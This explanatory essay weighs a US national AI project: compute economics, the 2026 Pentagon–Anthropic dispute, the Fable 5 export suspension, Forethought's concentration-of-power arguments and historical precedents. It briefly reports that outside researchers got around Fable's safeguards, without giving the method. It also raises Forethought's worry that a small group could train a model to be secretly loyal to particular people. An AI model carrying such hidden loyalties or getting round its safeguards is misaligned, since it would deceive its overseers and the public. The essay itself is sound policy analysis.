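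Anthropic could easily afford larger runs. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 15,000 H100s for 100 days, which uses up roughly $45 million of the chips' value if they last four years. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of this size therefore costs less than half a percent of that quarter's spending, before counting electricity and buildings. The company apparently had better uses for the rest, such as serving customers and running experiments.

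A developer usually trains a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and researchers track its errors with a number called the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks such as writing code, and the training program rewards good results. A giant run helps pretraining most directly, but much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), citing Kaplan's article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic tested the models in different configurations, so small gaps in score mean little.

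Models whose weights anyone can download show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that models of equal pretraining quality still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is not sure the result applies to the leading private developers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that Epoch's capability index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning.

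Pretraining has not stalled. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining results had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Capability scores have not sped up correspondingly, and researchers disagree about why.

Algorithmic progress changes what a head start in computing is worth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold. If training compute also grows fourfold, then:

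growth in effective compute = 4 × 6 = 24 times a year

A training run ten times larger is 1.7 years ahead if only chips are growing, but about nine months ahead if methods are improving too. Pooling alone, which provides four to five times the chips, gives a lead of five or six months. By this measure, Berg and Ho's "two years" fairly describes the project's lead in training compute but is more than double its lead in capability.

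Kaplan's figures can also support the case for a national project. If leading models need only 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ with the same methods would be 2,000 times larger. Algorithmic gains of sixfold a year would take about four years to match that. Developers may be holding back because very large models cost too much to run for millions of customers, but a government building a model for its own use could ignore that problem. However, no one has tested today's methods near that scale, and a much larger model might need more good training data than exists. A test at ten or twenty times the size of current runs would help settle the question before anyone merged the industry.

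### Chips for experiments

More chips could speed up progress even without a much larger training run. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improved methods help little in small training runs but more in large ones. If so, some of what looks like algorithmic progress also needs a growing supply of chips.

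METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attributed about 80 percent of the past year's acceleration to AI itself. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is under half once one counts the extra chips that Anthropic would have bought to keep its faster researchers busy. He uses this formula:

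software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, a developer with 4.5 times the chips and the same researchers makes software progress about twice as fast. Algorithmic efficiency would then grow 36-fold a year instead of sixfold, and overall progress would be about 1.6 times as fast. Unlike the gain from one large run, this speedup would last as long as the developer had the extra chips, if new ideas stayed as easy to find.

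That is the best argument that pooling would raise the pace, but 1.6 is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Separate companies are already running experiments on the country's chips. Pooling helps if those companies are repeating each other's work in secret, but much less if they try different ideas and soon learn each other's results. Reaching 1.6 would also require that the researchers stay and that the merged project not get bogged down in bureaucracy.

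### What a government could still add

Money is the thing that AI developers need least from the government, but several other things are harder for them to buy.

Electricity probably matters most. The government can prioritize equipment orders, speed up its own reviews of power plants and transmission lines, and offer federal land. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, write that China is adding power generation five times as fast as the United States, so electricity may limit American developers more over time than chips do. They especially want the government to build nuclear plants and other new supply. Both would come too late for a training run in 2027.

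Priority orders for chips would help less than they seem to, because each chip sent to the project would be one fewer for other developers. Klein lists Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC as the companies that capture most of the spending inside data centers. The last three are Korean or Taiwanese, and an American priority order has little force over their factories abroad.

Security is worth more if algorithms matter more than chips, because a rival can copy a method far more easily than a data center. Anthropic seems to agree, since it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published assessment, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. Better protection against spies would not speed up American progress, and could slow it, but it could stop American discoveries from speeding up rivals. Forethought's *Should There Be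 Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a government could protect several companies from spies without merging them.

The government could also supply data and research that companies neglect. Chessen and Martell propose recording how experts solve real problems, collecting data from robots, and publicly funding alternatives to the design behind today's language models. If better methods now drive progress, funding a wider search for them might do more than a larger training run. The Pentagon's record with expert systems is a reason to spread that money across many teams.

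### If the rival mobilizes too

An American project could bring more capable models sooner without widening the United States' lead over China. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, warns that centralizing American development might prompt China to do the same. Both countries would then speed up, and the American lead could stay the same or shrink.

How much each country gains from pooling its chips depends on how scattered they were beforehand. If the leading American developer holds a bit under a quarter of the country's AI computing, as Berg and Ho's figures imply, pooling would multiply its computing by 4.5. With effective compute growing 24-fold a year, American models would arrive nearly six months sooner. The Chinese shares used here are invented for illustration. If China's leading developer holds only an eighth of its country's computing, pooling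 would bring Chinese models forward by nearly eight months, and an American lead of eight months would shrink to about six. If it already holds half, China would gain less than three months and the American lead would grow to 11. In both cases, the world would reach each level of capability about six months earlier.

China might also respond by trying to slow the United States down. Forethought mentions a blockade of Taiwan and greater efforts to steal models. A single project would be easier to defend than several, but it would also be a more valuable target, and Forethought doesn't know which effect is larger. It calls its whole analysis rough and offers no direct evidence of how Beijing would react.

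Supporters of a national project can argue that China might mobilize whatever the United States does, in which case holding back would only give up the lead. The Soviet bomb program gives this some support, since it began before Hiroshima. But it was small until then, and became a crash program once the Soviets saw that the United States had succeeded. Forethought also argues that moving faster early could allow a country to move more slowly later, because a longer lead would give it time to pause for safety work when its systems become dangerous. That works only if the lead grows and if leaders who justified the project as a race are then willing to pause.

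Recent models are cheap to train, which makes a lasting lead harder to hold. If 15,000 older chips running for 100 days can train a model near the frontier, a determined government could get that many despite American export controls. It would still need to know the training methods, so the United States might protect its lead better by guarding what its researchers know than by building one very large computer.

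## Could state control slow frontier AI down?

If a government takes charge of AI developers, researchers might quit and take with them some of the knowledge it wants to guard. Officials might also hold up decisions, and customers and investors might go elsewhere. The US government put pressure on developers in several ways in 2026, and none of them clearly slowed frontier AI. But it never forced a developer to do research against its will, which would probably do the most damage.

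### How control could backfire

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), an engineer who writes as jhallard and spent a few years at a frontier lab describes how state control might slow frontier AI down. The thought experiment starts from the Pentagon's real dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, and everything after that is invented.

In the story, the Pentagon gets a Claude model on the Pentagon's terms, but better models exist within three months. It demands the newest version, which refuses some military and surveillance tasks because of how Anthropic trained it. After a legal fight, the government compels Anthropic to retrain the model without these refusals. Retraining takes twice as long as usual because employees have stopped staying late and started writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior people quit within a month, probably starting with researchers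 who work on making models behave as intended. Investors fear a seizure, so the company struggles to pay for the chips it has ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats and more classified work, and then controls a company that has fallen behind.

This scenario depends on researchers being able to leave, and they can. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many leading researchers are already rich. Some have quit on principle before. Anthropic began when senior OpenAI employees left over safety. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's deal with the Pentagon, though one resignation is far from a mass departure.

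Staff who left would also take unwritten know-how with them, which a government cannot seize as it can chips, code and a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). According to jhallard, developers have no reliable recipe for a better model. Training runs succeed or disappoint for reasons the team cannot explain at first, and experienced people have to guess which settings to try and which odd results to pursue. The essay's main evidence is Meta, which hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up by early 2026. That suggests some know-how belongs to whole teams and does not move with individuals.

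On the other hand, some valuable knowledge must be easy to write down, or Anthropic would not have needed to keep details out of METR's published assessment. A rival can copy a training trick from a page of notes, though, and still not know which trick to look for next. A state that seized a lab would get its current model and the methods behind it, but staying at the frontier would still take people who could find the next methods. Soviet engineers who copied IBM's computers were similarly always a generation behind.

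Security clearances would shut out some of those people. The US government normally reserves clearances for citizens, and its vetting agency took around eight months to process a top-secret one in early 2025. Developers do not publish how many of their researchers are foreign nationals, but the think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Some of those with Chinese degrees have since become citizens, so the 38 percent figure overstates the share who could not get a clearance. Officials could grant exceptions, but secrecy would still keep cleared and uncleared colleagues from sharing results.

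Approvals could slow research even if nobody left:

rounds of research per year = 365 ÷ (days of work + days of approval)

Suppose a team needs 36 days to test an idea and learn from it, so that it gets through about ten rounds a year. If officials take nine days to approve each round, it gets through about eight, and progress is 20 percent slower for as long as the approvals last. A single 30-day holdup would cost the team 30 days once, and then it would return to its old speed. (These numbers are invented, and a team could do other work while it waited.)

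A government that merged developers might also reduce the number of independent research bets. OpenAI invested early in models that reason step by step, and jhallard credits that choice with OpenAI's later strength in mathematics and science. If four developers each had an independent 20 percent chance of finding the next such idea, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one would find it. A merged project that backed a single approach would have a 20 percent chance. It could fund all four approaches, but the same leaders would decide when to give up on each one.

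### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute was over Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its early dates come from the court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The later dates come mainly from *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Defense News.

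| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in the department's AI contracts. |
| February 24 | He gives Anthropic until February 27 to accept them. |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses. |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally declares Claude a significant supply chain risk. |
| March 6 | The department orders its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. |
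| April 8 | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the label. |
| August | A federal judge in San Francisco strikes down a parallel label under another law and blocks a government-wide ban on Anthropic. |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the first label, 2 to 1. |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |

In February the Pentagon threatened to force its orders on Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, but it then stopped buying from the company instead. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) notes that the government normally reserves the kind of label it gave Anthropic for foreign adversaries. Neither the threat nor the cutoff got the Pentagon a Claude model without the disputed limits. Anthropic never had to retrain a model, so its researchers had no forced work to resign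 over, and the central step in the thought experiment remains untested.

The label's effect on Anthropic's revenue is hard to find. Annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by June, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*, and in late May investors put in another $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion. Anthropic claims that the label cost it billions of dollars in business, though it has a strong reason to emphasize its losses because it is suing over the label. In April the appeals court agreed that the company would probably suffer "some irreparable harm" while the case went on.

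Revenue might have grown faster without the label. But Anthropic was short of chips, so when one customer left, it could probably sell the same computing capacity to another. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, and the judge in San Francisco had blocked the far more dangerous order, which would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. A company with idle chips, or without help from the courts, could have suffered much more.

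Rivals gained some military work. By mid-June, more than three months after the label, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Claude, according to Fortune (2026), but was still using it for the rest. The Pentagon also promised never again to depend on one supplier. These changes shifted customers among developers without slowing frontier AI.

The narrower label was still in force late in the year. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* quotes a senior official who said the August ruling had changed nothing at the Pentagon. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed several panels that sided with the executive branch since 2018. Stanciuc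 (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that Anthropic's stock market prospectus warns investors of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety views. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is little evidence of how likely such action is.

### The June order on early access

President Trump set up a review of new models on June 2, 2026, and it was still voluntary in December. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, the government gets a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, who can use it to strengthen their defenses against cyberattacks. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

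A 90-day review, unlike a 30-day one, can last longer than the time between model releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and its successor, Fable 5.1, 84 days later, on September 1. Under a full 90-day review, the company could have had a better model ready before partners saw the old one.

Even then, a review would mostly delay customers' access. If every release comes out 30 days late, the public stays 30 days behind, but capability still grows at the same rate because the developer can build the next model during the review. The review would slow progress if developers badly needed revenue or user feedback from one model to build the next. jhallard thinks they need the feedback, because customers' questions and corrections become training data.

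Fable 5 came out a week after the order, following weeks of testing in which the American and British governments took part. The order is not known to have delayed a release or reduced a developer's revenue. But the government went further ten days after signing it, restricting a model that was already on sale.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has fewer and goes only to vetted partners. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off both models from all foreign nationals, anywhere in the world. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for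 everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking ability of the more powerful version. Anthropic disputes this. It writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. It also says that government testers judged its safeguards extremely strong, both before and after it improved them. The testers' judgment supports Anthropic's account, but the public knows of it only through Anthropic.

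The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned on July 1, so customers went without it for 19 of the 84 days before its successor appeared.

The suspension also had some lasting effects on Anthropic. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. It sent senior technical staff to Washington and promised the government dedicated teams and a significant share of its computing for joint work. Those people and chips would otherwise have been available for other projects, though Anthropic has not said how many are involved.

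The order showed other companies how far a rule about nationality can reach. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that a customer could break such a rule if a foreign employee or contractor used the model even indirectly, through an internal tool that sends requests to it. A business might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model that officials are less likely to restrict. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

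Growth did slow afterward. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent on the previous quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers disappointing by the company's standards. He mostly blames customers' dislike of several Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI, and a requirement that Anthropic keep data from Fable users. Anthropic imposed the data requirement itself, to catch people trying to get around the safeguards. This security measure may therefore have lost the company more business than the government's order did, although some customers could have left because of both.

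Investors might have worried more than customers. While the order was still in force, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that the suspension had cut the chance of Anthropic going public by May 2027 from about 88 percent to 78 percent, mainly because regulators would want the company to explain the risk. Anthropic published its full prospectus in October.

By December the restriction had ended. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces a second successor, generally available at a price 20 percent below Fable 5.1's. But the government could apply the same export controls to another model without warning, and the next order might last longer than 19 days.

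### Would the scientists stay?

Wartime laboratories kept nearly all their scientists, which is the best historical evidence against the argument about staff. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, and he is famous partly because almost nobody else left. Foreign nationality did not stop the work either. Enrico Fermi was legally an enemy alien until October 1942, two months before his team produced the first chain reaction.

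Groves had planned to make the scientists at Los Alamos Army officers, but the Army had to give this up to keep them. Two leading physicists, I. I. Rabi and Robert Bacher, objected that scientists could not work well under military discipline. The laboratory stayed civilian, and the University of California ran it under contract. Many scientists, including Oppenheimer, left within months of Japan's surrender.

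They had also believed they were racing Hitler, and few other places could have employed them in nuclear physics. An AI researcher who dislikes a government contract in 2026 can join a competitor the next week. Merging all the leading laboratories at once would remove that option, so a full merger might lose fewer people than pressure on one company. Unhappy researchers could still move abroad or retire, and many can afford to.

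### Running a laboratory with few staff

jhallard admits that automation may undo the whole argument. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research would look like a defense contractor, and governments know how to manage those. A patient government could simply wait. Developers are trying to get there as fast as they can, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of its business plan.

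OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives an idea of how close this is. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or roughly $600,000 over a working year.

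A government could not yet run a laboratory this way. Agents still fail at more than half of these tasks, and people choose the tasks, check the results and decide what to do next. A project that needs five such tasks in a row, each with a 46 percent chance of success, would succeed about 2 percent of the time if no one fixed mistakes. That estimate is too pessimistic, since agents can try again, but somebody has to recognize the failures.

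The figures are more worrying for anyone who relies on researchers to resist the state over several years. The success rate doubled in seven months, and agents also leave written records of their work, so a government could seize some know-how that was previously unwritten. If that continues, control that would wreck a laboratory in 2026 might do much less damage by the end of the decade. The most useful people to keep would then be those who choose the problems and judge the answers, and there may be few of them.

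### China's choice

China has more power over its companies than the United States does, but it steers its leading AI laboratories without owning them. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering most chatbots to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, which makes it harder for them to leave.

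Beijing may be holding back partly to protect engineers' incentives, as the Cairo Review argues, but its 2020–2022 crackdown on internet companies probably matters too. Beijing halted the finance company Ant Group's share sale and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and investors lost more than $1 trillion. In February 2025 President Xi met private technology founders, including the head of the AI developer DeepSeek, to reassure them. Beijing also has less to gain from owning a laboratory because it can already direct chips and withhold permission.

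Government steering can also delay a model. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia's. The training kept running into technical problems, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for the training. The release slipped by months, much longer than Fable 5's 19 days, because the government had pushed DeepSeek toward chips that were not ready.

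## Would mobilization leave AI in fewer hands?

A government that merged the leading developers would leave frontier AI in fewer hands, but one that only bought from them could leave it in either fewer or more. Military orders helped young American chipmakers overtake established ones in the 1960s. In the 1990s, the number of large American weapons contractors fell from 51 to five. Much of the difference was due to whether the companies had civilian customers, how the government wrote its contracts and who could use the resulting knowledge.

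### Orders that helped newcomers

In 1955, Texas Instruments ranked fifth on a list of leading American transistor makers that Slomovic reproduces, behind older electronics firms such as Hughes and Philco. By 1960 it was first. It had set out to be the first company to offer the military a silicon transistor, which worked over a wider range of temperatures than the usual germanium ones, and for three years no other company made one. Fairchild was not on the 1955 list, but by 1965 it was third.

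Five of the ten leading makers of integrated circuits in 1975 had not been among the top ten semiconductor firms a decade earlier. The government had less to do with this later turnover, since by then it was buying only 8 percent of the industry's output.

The military's insistence on a second supplier for each part, known as "second sourcing", also helped newcomers. Some young firms taught larger companies to make their new chips, which reassured customers that the supply was reliable. Others made established companies' chips for income while they built their own markets. According to Slomovic, companies generally welcomed the arrangement.

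Wartime research contracts had a similar effect, drawing new firms to the places that OSRD funded most. But military money could also strengthen a company that was already large, as the SAGE air defense project strengthened IBM.

### From 51 contractors to five

The figures for weapons come from the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). The five remaining large contractors were Boeing, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon. The number of American suppliers fell in every major category of weapon, including these:

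| Weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the decline happened by 1998, while military budgets were shrinking after the Cold War. At a 1993 dinner that executives nicknamed the Last Supper, Pentagon leaders warned contractors that the budget could not support them all. According to a study cited by the Department of Defense, defense mergers were worth $10 billion to $11 billion a year when military spending was falling, compared with $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after September 11, 2001. Companies that lose a competition may also wait many years for the next one, and some cannot afford to keep their engineers that long.

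The number of contractors fell most when military spending dropped sharply. Frontier AI developers have many other customers, so a drop like that would hurt them less than it hurt missile makers. A company that sells AI only for drones or intelligence work would be about as vulnerable as a missile maker.

Contractors can also become hard to replace. A company that keeps the rights to a weapon's designs may be the only one able to repair or upgrade it. In the categories that cover major weapons and equipment, only 15 to 40 percent of the money goes to contracts with more than one bidder, compared with about 54 percent across the Defense Department. AI models seem easier to replace. The Pentagon moved most of its AI work off Claude within months, but it could not replace a fighter jet that quickly.

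### Open and narrow contests

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how the wording of a contract affects new companies. It examines an Air Force program that gives small businesses research money through contests. The Air Force had always held narrow contests, which specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it also began holding open contests, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. A first award was worth about $50,000 in an open contest and $150,000 in a narrow one.

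Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants on either side of a cutoff. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because better companies are more likely to win. Three officials scored each application separately, and the budget determined how many companies won. Companies just above and just below the cutoff were probably very similar, so a large difference in how they fared afterward was probably due to the award.

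The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program. The researchers followed them until early 2023. The table shows how much winning changed a company's chance of each outcome:

| Outcome | Open contest | Narrow contest |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside the program | +11.4 points | No gain |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | No gain |
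| A new patent | +8.9 points | No gain |
| More awards from the same program | No effect | More likely, but the evidence is weak |

The estimates are imprecise, and almost 10 percent of applicants to the open contests already had venture capital, compared with about 2 percent in the narrow contests. To check whether this difference explained the results, the researchers looked at 507 companies that had applied to a narrow contest before trying an open one. Winning an open contest still raised these companies' chance of getting a defense contract by about 15 percentage points. The gain in venture capital was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other differences, so it may depend more on which companies apply.

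Howell and colleagues think open contests work because companies know of uses for their technology that the Air Force has not thought of. An award also lets a start-up show investors that a very large customer is interested. Anduril, which makes military hardware and software, won its first government contract in an open contest in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had at least $756 million in contracts, and in 2024 the Air Force chose it over Boeing and Lockheed Martin as one of two companies to build a new drone aircraft.

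Open contests of this kind would probably add many companies that build on frontier models but few that train them, because $50,000 buys almost no training compute. The contests could still keep the government from depending on whatever the largest developers choose to offer.

### Who gets the knowledge

AT&T is an example of the military protecting a dominant company, and of what can happen when that company has to share its inventions. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T, which controlled nearly all long-distance telephone service in the United States, from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. The Defense Department relied heavily on AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, and wanted the company left intact.

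According to *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (Greene, 1983), the court opinion in a later case against the company, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson then sent the attorney general a letter that AT&T had written for him. It warned that a breakup would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation". The two sides settled in 1956, and AT&T kept Western Electric. A congressional committee later blamed this outcome on the Defense Department's lobbying and the attorney general's lack of interest in pursuing the case.

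But the settlement also made AT&T license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3 percent of all US patents then in force, for free to almost anyone who asked. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compares these patents with others from the same year and field that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. Over the next five years, other companies' citations of the AT&T patents rose by 17 percent relative to the comparison group. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors but about 6 percent among large, old companies.

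There was no such increase in telephone equipment, the business the lawsuit targeted. AT&T still made the equipment and bought it for its own network, and it refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made. Free knowledge therefore helped newcomers only where they could also reach customers.

The Pentagon's chip program of the 1980s, VHSIC, had the opposite problem. There were plenty of civilian customers, but the Pentagon limited commercial use of the technology to keep it from the Soviet Union. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices cited possible restrictions as a reason for staying out. The program went from nine contractors in its planning stage to six and then three. The Pentagon tried to spread the technology among weapons makers, and nearly half of the companies that won contracts to put the chips into existing weapons had not helped develop them. The original contractors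 would have preferred more freedom to sell to civilians and less help for their rivals.

AI contracts in 2026 combine features of these cases. As in second sourcing, the Pentagon has promised not to depend on one AI supplier. But it buys from several developers that already have frontier models, and it does not ask any of them to teach a newcomer how to train one. A mobilization meant to keep training methods from China would probably make such teaching harder. Strict security rules would also take a larger share of a small developer's income than of a large one's. Contracts alone would probably leave the number of frontier developers about the same, while secrecy could make it harder for others to join them.

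### One project

Consolidation would change much more. Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. A merged project would have no domestic rival with the expertise and motive to expose its failures. Competition also pushes companies to sell good models widely and cheaply, whereas a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself and the government, leaving everyone else further behind. A merged project would probably also work more closely with the White House, since a president has limited time and could give one project more attention than each of several.

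At the extreme, Forethought fears that a small group with sole access to the most capable systems might use them to stage a coup and seize permanent control. The group might also train a model to be secretly loyal to particular people, and with fewer independent experts, this might go unnoticed.

A government could design the project to reduce these dangers. Forethought suggests limiting it to pretraining and safety testing, then letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law could require the project to disclose its capabilities and risks, and forbid it to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media. Forethought considers these protections weaker than competition. A company shares its models to avoid losing customers, but a project that shares them because of a rule can stop when the rule changes.

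Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, but it calls the question very unclear. It thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than whether there is one project or several. Its guess also depends on the debatable judgments that the government could protect several companies from spies and keep them from cutting corners to win, and that the risk of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals is below 10 percent. Someone who thought this risk was much higher might accept more concentrated power if a single project would be more careful.

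Some people argue that AI will end up in one project anyway, because training will become too expensive for several. Forethought disagrees, and its reasoning comes down to a simple ratio:

number of projects the market can support ≈ total revenue ÷ cost of one project

If advanced AI earned $300 billion a year and staying at the frontier cost $100 billion, three projects could cover their costs. (These figures are invented, and the true number would be lower because competition reduces prices.)

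The leading developer might also pull far ahead once AI automates AI research. To prevent this, Forethought suggests making the leader sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. At the recent pace of progress, this would leave buyers about nine months behind.

Forethought also counts on antitrust law to discourage a monopoly. The AT&T settlement is a reason to doubt that it would, because the Defense Department helped that dominant company avoid a breakup by arguing that national security required keeping it intact.

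### The case for public ownership

Some supporters of public ownership also worry about concentrated power, but they see it in the companies that lead AI now. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that both companies began with promises to serve humanity and gave in to pressure from investors. (Nathan Sanders is a data scientist, not the senator who proposed taxing AI companies' stock.) If the companies fail financially, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over and make them public agencies.

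The agencies would do research like national laboratories, supervised by Congress, which already oversees about $200 billion of research spending. Local or regional bodies would run the data centers like water or electricity utilities. Schneier and Sanders expect public models to be more transparent, to carry no advertising and to learn only from properly licensed data. They also expect cooperation to save some of the energy and money that rival companies spend on similar training runs. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

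The proposal depends on a collapse that had not happened by December 2026. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter, but its revenue was still growing quickly. Schneier and Sanders also want to bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and accept that some would leave. The agencies could then fall behind the frontier if private competitors remained.

Public ownership does not guarantee public accountability, especially in a security project. The Manhattan Project was government-owned, yet Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president. NASA, a civilian agency, worked far more openly and had to defend its budget to Congress every year. The agencies that Schneier and Sanders describe resemble NASA, but a project built to keep secrets from China would be more like the Manhattan Project.

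They put their trust in elections and Congress, while Forethought puts more in rival companies. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some support to both views. Anthropic could refuse the military's terms and challenge the resulting punishment in court, whereas a government laboratory under the defense secretary would have had little power to do either. But Anthropic's executives chose the limits they were defending and could drop them, and voters cannot remove those executives.

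## Would AI progress come in bigger jumps?

A national project that pooled American AI chips would probably cause one jump, equal to about a year of growth in training compute. The atomic bomb advanced explosives by as much as thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, and no government could get enough chips to cause a jump that large in AI. Larger jumps could still happen if AI systems took over most AI research, or if a project worked in secret for years and then revealed all its results at once.

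### Ten large jumps in history

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might arrive, spent several years looking for discontinuities in the history of technology. It started from about ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused one, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, and ended up examining 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each trend, the researchers fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to past records and extended it. Then they compared each new record with that forecast:

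size of the jump = year the old trend would have reached the record − year it actually happened

Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, pound for pound, to about twice as powerful, doubling about once every 500 years. The plutonium bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump of just over 11 more doublings. At the earlier pace, that jump would have taken more than 5,500 years, or about 7,000 using AI Impacts' more exact data.

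Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that ten events were each worth more than a century of earlier progress and stood out clearly from the noise in the data. Four of them have military roots:

| Event | What jumped | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude a man-made object could reach | About 1 mile | 25 miles |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Fastest ocean liners | About four times faster |
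| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per pound, compared with TNT | About 2 | About 4,500 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York | About 14 hours | About 24 minutes |

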